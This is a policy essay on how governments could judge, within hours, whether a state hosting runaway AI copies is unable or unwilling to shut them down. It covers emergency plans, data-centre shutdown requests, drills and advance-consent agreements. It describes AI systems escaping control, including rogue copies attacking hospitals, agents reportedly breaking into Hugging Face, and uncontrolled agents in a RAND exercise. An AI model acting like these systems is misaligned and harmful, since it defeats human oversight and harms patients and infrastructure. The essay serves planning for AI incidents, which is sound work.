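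Pakistan could evidently reach Mir. Some officials may have believed he was dead, but Pakistan found him within months of having a strong reason to look, so the earlier failure was at least partly a failure to try. The arrest is weaker evidence of what Pakistan's leaders wanted by 2022, because a government that cared only about leaving the grey list would have done the same, and keeping quiet about it at home reduced the political backlash. FATF sent a team to verify the reforms on site and see whether they would last. A government's actions after the pressure ends are better evidence of its will than the steps it takes to end the pressure.

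A state that acts only after being pressured can look as if it had been pretending, even if it truly could not act before, because pressure often comes with new means to act, as it did in Saudi Arabia and Cambodia. Pressure may also lead a weak government to arrest harmless people just to improve its figures.

### The offer of help

An offer of help is the most important test because it removes the excuse of lacking means. If H says it has no engineers and another country offers some, H must let them work or give a different reason for not acting. The offer has to specify who would come, what they would touch and when they would leave, and it has to be enough for the job. Ten laptops and a training course next spring would not stop the copies tonight, so turning them down would not show whether H was pretending.

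Offering a state money is a poor test of whether it truly cannot act, because a state that is pretending will take the money too. Offering to send skilled people is a better test because they can see what is happening around them. But a pretending state can accept them and then obstruct them by delaying their visas, showing them the wrong building or keeping them busy with lectures, so acceptance should count fully as evidence of inability only when the helpers reach the machines.

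A refusal of help is harder to interpret, as the *Kursk* showed. The submarine sank on a Saturday. On Monday Rear-Admiral Einar Skorgen of Norway offered help by hotline to Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, the head of Russia's Northern Fleet. Popov thanked him but said he did not need it, The Independent reported. On Tuesday the Kremlin rejected American and British offers, saying it had more than enough resources, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin navigates shoals of sea disaster*. Russia accepted a British rescue craft on Wednesday on Putin's orders. The craft coped better with strong currents than the Russian ones and could dock with a submarine tilted by up to 60 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Brings In Britain to Help Rescue Sub*. All 118 men died, probably before foreign help could have saved them.

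A state's refusal of help does not prove bad intent. When the submarine Kursk sank in 2000, Russia wanted its sailors back and lacked the divers to reach them, but it still refused help for days. A Moscow newspaper wrote that the Kremlin would have to "step on its own self-esteem" to accept. Russia also did not want NATO forces near a secret vessel, according to EBSCO. A Russian vice-admiral said afterwards that the navy had been confident its own rescue capsules would work.

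A refusal can make a state unwilling under the counterfactual definition without proving that the state lied about its own means or is protecting anybody. Fear of spying could explain H's refusal as well as it explains Russia's. Pride explains H's refusal less well. The Russian navy was claiming to be strong, but H has already told the world that it cannot cope, so it would lose less face by letting engineers in.

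### Help from someone the host state trusts

If H distrusts the country offering help, the same help can come through a third party. Myanmar accepted such an arrangement after Cyclone Nargis, which struck on 2 and 3 May 2008 and left about 140,000 people dead or missing. On 9 May the military government said it welcomed money and emergency goods but "was not ready" for foreign search teams or journalists. By 12 May it had approved three of 29 visa applications from international charities and one of 25 from UN agencies, according to UN figures cited in *The Legal Politics of Jurisdiction* (2014).

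On the day of that announcement, Myanmar also granted visas to an assessment team from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), of which it is a member. Ten days later, ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed to lead the relief effort. Myanmar accepted after being assured that nobody would politicise the aid, and then admitted relief workers of any nationality. *A Humanitarian Call* (Kamal, Abel and colleagues, 2010) describes how a group chaired by Myanmar, with three members each from ASEAN, the UN and the government, ran daily operations. ASEAN published this account of its own success, but DARA's *HRI 2009 Myanmar* (2010), an outside assessment, also credits ASEAN's diplomacy with securing access for relief workers. DARA's statement that Myanmar refused international assistance for almost a month is too simple, since money and goods were arriving in the first week.

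Myanmar had evidently objected largely to who was in charge, because it admitted foreigners under ASEAN whom it had kept out before. The scholar Andrew Selth argues the generals genuinely feared an invasion. They may still have been indifferent to the victims, but their fear makes the visa refusals alone poor evidence of indifference.

An offer of engineers from a neutral country is a better test than an offer from the accusing country, because it leaves an honest state with fewer reasons to refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of pretenders and 50% of honest but suspicious states would refuse engineers from the country accusing them. Starting from even odds, a refusal raises the probability that H is pretending to only 62%. The outside government then offers engineers from a neutral country. Suppose that, among states that refused the first offer, 70% of pretenders but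 only 10% of honest states refuse again. A second refusal raises the probability to 92%, while an acceptance lowers it to 35%.

A state that is pretending can propose a friendly country as the neutral party, expecting it to ignore the pretence, or spend a week arguing over which countries are neutral. To limit this, both sides could start from a list of countries and each strike out those it distrusts by a set deadline. Even an honest negotiation can be slow. Two weeks after Cyclone Nargis, only half of Myanmar's 2.4 million survivors had received any help, and ASEAN's ministers had not yet met.

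### Who decides what the evidence means

Intercepted calls and paid informants often provide the best evidence that a state is pretending, but the government that has these sources usually can't reveal them without losing them. Other governments then have only its word. A government with a motive to accuse H anyway would be almost as likely to do so if H were innocent, so for everyone else the likelihood ratio of its accusation is close to one. Deeks expects a government that keeps its intelligence secret to face strong challenges unless it can later support its case with less sensitive material. Before a search, the accusing government could also give a neutral government a sealed list of what it expects the search to find, to open afterward.

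Some accusers have aims beyond ending the harm. In 2002 Russia said that Georgia could not restore order in the Pankisi Gorge, which helped to justify Russia's own bombing there. The United States, a friend of Georgia, condemned the bombing. But in May of that year the State Department had written that Georgia's government had not established effective control over the east of the country. The American statement is better evidence of Georgia's weakness than the Russian one, because it was inconvenient for the government that made it. The case also shows that outside governments can agree about what a state is able to do and still disagree about what that justifies.

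Standing reviews reduce the problem of accusers who have a stake in the outcome, since reviewers examine every member by the same rules, mostly when there is no crisis. FATF and nine regional bodies review more than 200 countries and territories this way. Under FATF's *Methodology* (2022), reviewers give each country two sets of marks. They first compare its laws and institutions, excluding bills still before parliament, with each of 40 recommendations, and mark it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They then judge how far it achieves eleven results, such as convicting money launderers or cooperating with foreign investigators, and rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low.

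A country's marks for its laws and for their effectiveness often differ widely. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Only 52% had adequate rules for revealing who really owns a company, and 9% were substantially effective at doing so, which means at least four in five of the countries with adequate rules were not getting the intended result. Of the 120 countries reviewed, 97% got one of the two lower marks for preventing money laundering and terrorist finance in the private sector. FATF complained that many governments took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. A new law is therefore weak evidence of will, even when it closes a real gap, as one did in the Philippines after the ILOVEYOU virus.

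A low mark for results doesn't show whether a country is unable or unwilling to act either, because a country without trained investigators and one that protects its launderers can both receive it. Comparing marks within one country helps more. If a country is good at convicting launderers who harm its own citizens but bad at helping foreign investigators, a general lack of means is a poor explanation for the difference. FATF's rules also require reviewers to look at each stage of a process, so they can see whether cases fail with the police, the prosecutors or the courts.

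The country has to prove its case, as under Judge Tomka's presumption, and if it produces no evidence, the reviewers must conclude that its system is not effective. A bad mark stands even if weak courts or corruption explain it. This is hard on an honest poor state, but the mark measures how well the system works, not whether the state is to blame. FATF's rules on results also guard against double counting. When one weakness affects several results, reviewers should give it the most weight where it is most relevant and less elsewhere.

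In the FATF round that began in 2024, countries also receive a list of key actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). Outsiders can then check whether a state has met dated requests that did not come from one hostile neighbour. A missed deadline will still be ambiguous, because failure is so common. Nearly 70% of the jurisdictions FATF had assessed showed major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist finance, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, and it is hard to believe that most of them are pretending.

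The reviews are also slow. Latvia was the first country reviewed under the new method. Reviewers visited in November 2024, and their report came out in February 2026, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* (2026). A similar review of how H handles dangerous computer systems could make an outside government's starting odds more accurate, but only if reviewers had finished it before the hospitals lost their records.

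## Settling the question within hours in an AI emergency

If the foreign hospitals in the State H case can manage without patient records for twelve hours, the outside government has twelve hours to work out whether H's officials are struggling to stop the copies or sheltering them, or to find useful steps that don't depend on the answer.

### What the emergency plans leave out

Published plans for AI emergencies mostly assume that the governments involved want to act. Somani and colleagues, in the summary of their RAND study, recommend that governments share more information, track computing resources, consider making companies report incidents, and coordinate better across borders. None of these recommendations addresses a host state that does nothing.

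*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, Class 1 measures shut down groups of computers or parts of a network, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, with catastrophic consequences. If all the copies are in one building, H needs only a Class 0 measure. Gruetzemacher concedes that no country could manage a major, widespread incident without other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty, and lists not discussing this among the paper's most significant limitations.

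In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want governments to draft treaties before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly afterwards. They would leave enforcement and the limits of sovereignty to a later stage of negotiation. That might help to get a draft written, but an outside government dealing with H needs answers on those points. They also propose cross-border teams of technical experts, which they think could most feasibly start among allies. Teams formed that way would have no arrangement with many of the host states whose good faith is in doubt.

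*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes eight criteria for when governments should alert one another. Under these criteria, governments would escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, if an AI system has helped someone with weapons of mass destruction, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have leaked, or if the developer has lost control. The copies in State H would meet the last condition. The criteria don't cover what other governments should do if H answers the call and then does nothing.

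None of the earlier cases involved an AI system that nobody controlled, so advice on telling within hours whether a state truly cannot act has to be inferred from cases involving gangs, guerrillas, a submarine and a cyclone.

### Six things to ask of State H

The outside government can divide its request to H into six acts.

| Request, from cheapest to hardest | What H needs | A claim of inability that could be true | A claim that is hard to believe |
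|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the call | One official with a telephone | The number was out of date, or the office was empty at night | Nobody in the government can take calls |
| Name the facility | Company and electricity records | The machines belong to several firms and H keeps no register | H can't find a building that uses as much power as a town |
| Preserve its records | An order to the operator | The operator keeps few records | Nobody can reach the operator all day |
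| Cut its network link | The network companies that serve the building | H doesn't know about every line | H can't give orders to network companies that it has ordered to shut down before |
| Cut its power | The grid operator, and someone inside to stop the generators | The building is running on backup power | The grid operator can't disconnect one large customer |
| Admit foreign experts | A signed permission | The building is in a war zone, or its foreign owner won't let anyone in | No official has the authority to sign |

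Admitting foreign experts comes last because it is politically the hardest. It takes less equipment than cutting off the power, but the experts might see things inside the building that H would rather hide.

If all the copies are in one large data centre, H needs very few people to shut them down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward when they are confined to data centres. A manager who knows the building, a few technicians and a police officer with a written order might be enough, and nearly every state has those. H could say that the operator refuses to cooperate, but it would have to explain why the police haven't gone to the data centre.

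H would have a much better excuse if the copies were on rented machines spread over many firms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that finding every machine a rogue system is using could be very difficult or effectively impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between a model on known infrastructure, which its owner can disconnect, and activity that crosses several organisations, which may continue after someone switches off the original system. Suppose the copies are on machines at forty firms, some of which rent from one another. H's officials might deal with thirty of them by evening and still leave the hospitals in trouble. The continuing harm would prove little about H's intentions, but H could produce a list of the firms it had called, with the times and the answers, and if it had no such list after a day, it probably hadn't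 been calling.

H might also say that the building's operator takes orders from another country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. The outside government can call a foreign operator's headquarters directly. If the operator is one of its own companies, it may be able to order the shutdown without H's police. But Richardson and colleagues warn that control over a data centre depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation as well as a legal claim.

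Researchers could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects, so an outside government might not know whom to call. That is a poor excuse for H, because H can find out who pays the building's electricity bill.

H's most believable claim is that it doesn't know what is running inside. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If a leading AI company needed four days to recognise its own agents, an honest interior ministry could easily fail to identify the copies in somebody else's building overnight.

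But H can switch off a data centre without knowing what is running in it. Its ignorance excuses only its failure to stop the copies while leaving other customers' machines running. H might answer that its own hospitals use the same data centre and that a full shutdown would hurt them more than the copies are hurting hospitals abroad. That claim is about the harm a shutdown would do rather than H's ability to carry one out, and the outside government should ask H to name the hospitals.

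Almost any state, including H, could also plausibly claim that it lacks a specific legal power to stop AI systems. Perez examined forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. H's police, electricity and telecommunications laws may still give it enough power to stop them.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. By their classification, nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for AI agents and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. These figures are rough because they depend on the models' estimates of what could have happened, but they are a reason not to dismiss too quickly a state's claim that it lacks the technical means to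 act.

### What governments have switched off before

A state that has already shut down its internet or rationed its electricity has shown that it can do some of what an AI emergency would require. Many states have done one or the other. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, some national and others limited to a single region.

Governments can shut down the internet very fast. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers disconnected nearly all their networks within about half an hour. Iran took about a day to do much the same in November 2019. Iraq has repeatedly cut its internet for a few hours on the mornings of school exams to stop cheating. A government that can do this can reach its network companies and expects them to obey.

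Even very weak states can cut off internet access. Afghanistan lost nearly all of its access for about two days from 29 September 2025, after the Taliban had banned fibre connections in several provinces. The Taliban government denied banning the internet and blamed worn-out cables, but the earlier bans make that hard to believe. An outside government that relied on an index of state capacity would have underestimated the Taliban's ability to disrupt a network.

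Electricity rationing is closer to what H would need. South Africa cut power to different areas in rotation on more than 300 days in 2023 because it was short of electricity. In January 2022 Kazakhstan shut down the internet during unrest, and the computing power devoted to mining bitcoin fell by more than a tenth worldwide because so many of the machines were there. Later that month, during a power shortage, the national grid operator cut off electricity to registered cryptocurrency mines, which are a kind of data centre.

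Unregistered mines took longer to close. In March 2022 the Kazakh authorities announced they had closed more than a hundred, some of which they linked to businessmen close to the former president. H could likewise disconnect a registered data centre quickly but be slow to find an unregistered one, perhaps because of poor records, powerful owners or both.

These precedents have limits. Shutting down the country's internet would hurt H's own hospitals, so H could reasonably refuse to do it even if it has done so during exams. Being able to disconnect everyone also doesn't prove that H can find every line into one building, and a data centre can keep running on its own generators after the grid operator cuts it off. Past shutdowns are most useful for challenging a particular excuse. If H says that its network companies won't take orders at night, but they took such orders during last year's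 protests, H has to explain what has changed.

### Nine hours in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models, which gives a rough measure of how quickly a capable state acts. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the times. Officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull its latest model, without success. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to one of the models, Fable, by about 10 p.m.

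The withdrawal came about nine hours after the telephone call and four and a half after the letter. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

H's task could be harder or easier than in the American case. The American government was dealing with a domestic company that fully controlled the models and was ready to obey a written order. H might face a foreign operator and copies that their developer can't switch off remotely. But Anthropic had to end a service used by a great many customers, while H may need only to disconnect one building.

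If a government as strong as that of the United States needed nine hours, H's failure to stop the copies within three hours is no evidence of pretence. Anthropic's response also makes it believable that H's officials could call an operator without success. But the Americans sent their letter within four and a half hours of the call. If H hasn't sent its operator a written order by the end of the day, technical difficulty can't be the reason.

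### The first hour, the first day and the first week

Different evidence becomes available at different times, and each kind has an innocent explanation that the outside government should check before relying on it.

| Time since the first call | What the outside government can observe | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Whether H answers, puts someone with authority on the line and contacts the operator | Night-time, a wrong number, a polite official with no power, or a mistake about where the copies are |
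| First day | Whether H issues a written order, whether the building's network disappears, and whether H accepts remote help | Backup power, a second network line, a shutdown by the operator without H, or a staged police visit |
| First week | Whether the records survive and match what others know, whether experts reach the machines, and whether H explains its delays | Records lost in the shutdown, or cooperation that began only under pressure |

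In the first hour, the outside government can learn more by calling the data centre's operator than by listening to H's foreign ministry. If H says it has ordered a shutdown but the operator has heard nothing, there is reason to doubt H, though the order may just be delayed. If the hospitals recover this early, that is still poor evidence of H's efforts, because the hospitals' own technicians may have blocked the traffic.

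People can also fail to do something easy for innocent reasons. Perez describes a man who fell and got trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Officials in H might each assume that someone else has called the data centre. The outside government should therefore ask one named official to call it, then call that official back.

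The worst early mistake would be to accuse the wrong country. The machines attacking the hospitals may only be relaying traffic from somewhere else, in which case H's police could search the building honestly and find nothing. Hugging Face's experience suggests that victims often won't know the source on the first day. The outside government should tell H how sure it is of the address, and if H says it looked and found nothing, the government should check that answer.

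Physical results should appear by the end of the first day. Internet providers tell one another which addresses they can reach, and researchers publish these announcements, so outsiders can often see within minutes that a network has gone offline. Electricity meter readings would also be good evidence, but H would have to share them. Neither proves who acted, because a frightened operator may have pulled the cables before H's police arrived, and H could then claim credit.

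A week allows time to compare H's records with those held by others. If a hospital logged traffic from the building that the building's records don't show, either someone has altered the building's records or they come from a different machine. The offer-of-help test also becomes clearer, because by then a neutral country's engineers will have either reached the machines or spent days waiting for permission. But H's behaviour after a week of foreign pressure shows less about what it wanted on the first night.

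The most telling evidence against ransomware havens took years to emerge. It included Russia's police arresting some hackers and leaving others alone, and how much time the REvil defendants would serve. In an AI emergency, an outside government can use H's record on such matters only if someone compiled it beforehand.

### When the reason for inaction stops mattering

One could object that it doesn't matter whether H is weak or lying while patients are in danger. The hospitals need the copies switched off either way, so the outside government should do whatever stops the copies and ask about motives later. The United States took this view of Pakistan when it raided bin Laden's house.

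The objection is largely right about the first hours. A good many steps make sense under either answer:

- The hospitals' technicians can block traffic from the data centre and switch to paper or backup records.
- The developer can cancel the passwords and accounts that the copies are using.
- The outside government can save its own logs, warn other countries, ring the operator's headquarters and put the six requests to H.
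- It can offer H remote help from a country H trusts.

Other steps depend on whether H is pretending. It should get intelligence, money and equipment only if it truly cannot act. Public blame may push a pretender to act, but it could lead an honest minister to stop taking calls. Isolating H, by persuading companies in neighbouring countries to stop carrying its traffic, might protect the foreign hospitals, but it would also cut off H's own hospitals and any engineers helping them from abroad. An attack on the building would raise the legal problems of using force on another state's territory.

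RAND's crisis exercises offer some evidence that leaders would want to know who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which participants played the senior American officials who advise the president. They faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source and learned, about a week later in the scenario, that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The responses they preferred if the attacker was China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else were "mutually incompatible", so they put a high value on identifying the attacker quickly.

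The participants were asking who had attacked, not whether a host state could stop the attack, so the exercises support the point only by analogy. But the practical difficulty is similar, because a government can't share its best intelligence with H and also keep it secret from H. It can sometimes share only part of it. For example, it might give H the address of one building and hold back the rest for an hour or two to see what happens.

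Whether a state is unable or unwilling to act therefore matters less in the first hours of an AI emergency than in a long dispute over ransomware, but it becomes important again once no harmless steps are left to take.

### When a two-hour test is worth the delay

Suppose the outside government has reached that point and puts the chance that H is pretending at 40%. It must either work with H, which means sharing everything it knows, or isolate H. It could first ask H to preserve the data centre's records and send its customer list within two hours. All the numbers that follow are invented.

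Suppose the damage from each mistake is measured in additional cancelled operations, in H and abroad. Isolating H when it is honest leads to 300 more cancellations than working with it, and working with H when it is pretending leads to 500 more than isolating it. Without a test, the expected loss is 60% × 300 = 180 operations from isolating H and 40% × 500 = 200 from working with it. The outside government should therefore isolate H, though the difference is small.

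Now suppose that 80% of pretenders would fail to send the list in time, but only 20% of honest states.

| H's response | Chance of this response | Probability that H is pretending | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | | 40% | Isolate H | 180 |
| H sends the list | 56% | 14% | Work with H | 71 |
| H doesn't send it | 44% | 73% | Isolate H | 82 |

Averaged over the two responses, the expected loss after the test is 56% × 71 + 44% × 82, or about 76 operations. The test saves about 104 operations, so it is worth a two-hour wait if waiting loses fewer than 52 operations an hour.

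A two-hour delay isn't worth it if the hospitals do nothing and would lose 80 operations an hour, but it is if blocking traffic and switching to backup records would cut the loss to 30 an hour. Steps that are right whether the state is unable to act or only pretending are therefore valuable partly because they allow more time to find out which is true.

A poor test is worth much less. If it were three in the morning in H, perhaps 40% of honest states would also miss the deadline, and only 60% of pretenders might miss it because the others had a harmless list ready. The same two hours would then save only 28 operations, and waiting would be worthwhile only below 14 an hour. The test would also be worthless if the outside government were already 90% sure that H was pretending, because even if H sent the list, the probability would fall only to 69% and isolation would still be the better choice.

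A state that is pretending is likely to ask for two more hours. The outside government should set the deadline before it makes its request, and should treat any extension as a new test, granted only if what it might learn is worth the further delay. An honest official can make an extension easier to justify by sending something in the meantime, such as the name of the person copying the list.

### What governments could agree beforehand

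Most of the difficulty during an emergency would come from things governments could have arranged earlier, starting with whom to call. The forum Just Security notes that diplomatic channels for a rapid, coordinated response to AI harms don't exist. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, has a 24-hour network of contact points, but only member states can use it, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation.

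The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to fill part of the gap. After a summit in September 2026, they announced that they would set up a communication mechanism for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a channel for rapid warnings as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. In December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines with China, according to Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). A hotline between great powers would do little to help State H unless State H had one too.

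Test calls would make a contact point much more useful as evidence, because outside governments could measure how often an honest H fails to pick up instead of guessing. If H's duty officer has answered 23 of 24 unannounced night-time calls over two years, silence during an emergency is surprising and needs an explanation, but it would be weak evidence if he had answered only half.

A register of large data centres would deal with the second request on the list. It would need to give each building's address, operator, network companies and grid connection, and the people who can switch it off at night. Kazakhstan's experience with cryptocurrency mines suggests that registration makes a large difference, and the missing operators in the study by Richardson and colleagues suggest that public information falls well short.

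Drills would show what H can do. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend scenario exercises for decision-makers, and H could go further by disconnecting part of a real data centre and timing how long it takes. Outsiders could then compare that time with H's later claims. A government that planned to claim later that it could not act might deliberately do badly in the drill. But it would then attract offers of training and equipment, and investors might ask why its data centres were so hard to switch off in a fire.

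H could also pass the laws it lacks. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an AI agent at each site where someone can do so, and emergency authority to order that the underlying infrastructure be interrupted. Gruetzemacher would design automatic cut-offs that leave the system disconnected if they fail. Governments could apply the same idea to their procedures by having the operator disconnect the building if no official answers within an agreed time.

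The most useful arrangement would be for H to consent to help in advance. If the developer of an AI system reported losing control of it, engineers from a listed country could start work remotely after, say, three hours, unless a named official objected in writing and gave a reason. H could then no longer block foreign help by doing nothing, as it can now.

Nuclear accidents offer a partial precedent. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet government had announced it. Within five months, governments had adopted one treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. Under the assistance treaty, a state that asks for help stays in overall charge of the helpers on its territory. Advance consent would go further than this treaty, which doesn't oblige a state to ask for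 help.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and false alarms

Many governments will dislike this. According to figures in a Lawfare article, more than fifty countries had started nearly 130 initiatives by January 2026 to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. The article argues that AI sovereignty mainly requires protecting the infrastructure from unauthorised access by other states. A government that has just spent billions on a national data centre won't want to promise foreigners access to it.

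Most of the six requests don't require one. H's own staff can answer the telephone, preserve records and cut cables without showing anyone a model. Only the last request brings in foreigners, and H could choose them from a list it had approved. Consent given in advance is also an exercise of sovereignty, if H can withdraw it. But a poor state that depends on foreign companies for its computers may not feel free to refuse, so its consent would be less voluntary than it looked.

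Secrecy is a harder objection. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An agreement could respect that by letting outsiders monitor only the network link and the electricity meter, which would show whether the building was off but not what had been in it. H would then have to search for remaining copies by itself, and outsiders would have to trust what it reported.

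A register of data centres would also be a list of targets for saboteurs and foreign armies. H could keep it sealed and disclose entries one at a time as an emergency required. That would protect the other entries, but no outsider could check beforehand whether the list was complete. Military data centres would probably stay off it. If the copies were running in one of those, H might well say that it couldn't identify the facility, and the register would not help disprove this.

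Governments would also worry about false alarms, since a rival could invent an emergency to shut down H's best data centre for a day. The order against Anthropic shows that this fear isn't foolish. The American government disclosed no specific national security finding to support the order, and the company disputed that the models were dangerous enough to justify it. Full access returned only on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. An agreement could limit the first disconnection to a few hours, require the accuser to produce its evidence before any extension, and make the accuser pay for the damage if the alarm was false.

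Some honest governments would still refuse to sign, so a refusal in calm times is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The evidence would be stronger if a state had signed, answered its test calls and passed its drills, then stopped responding when the copies were in a building that mattered to someone in power.
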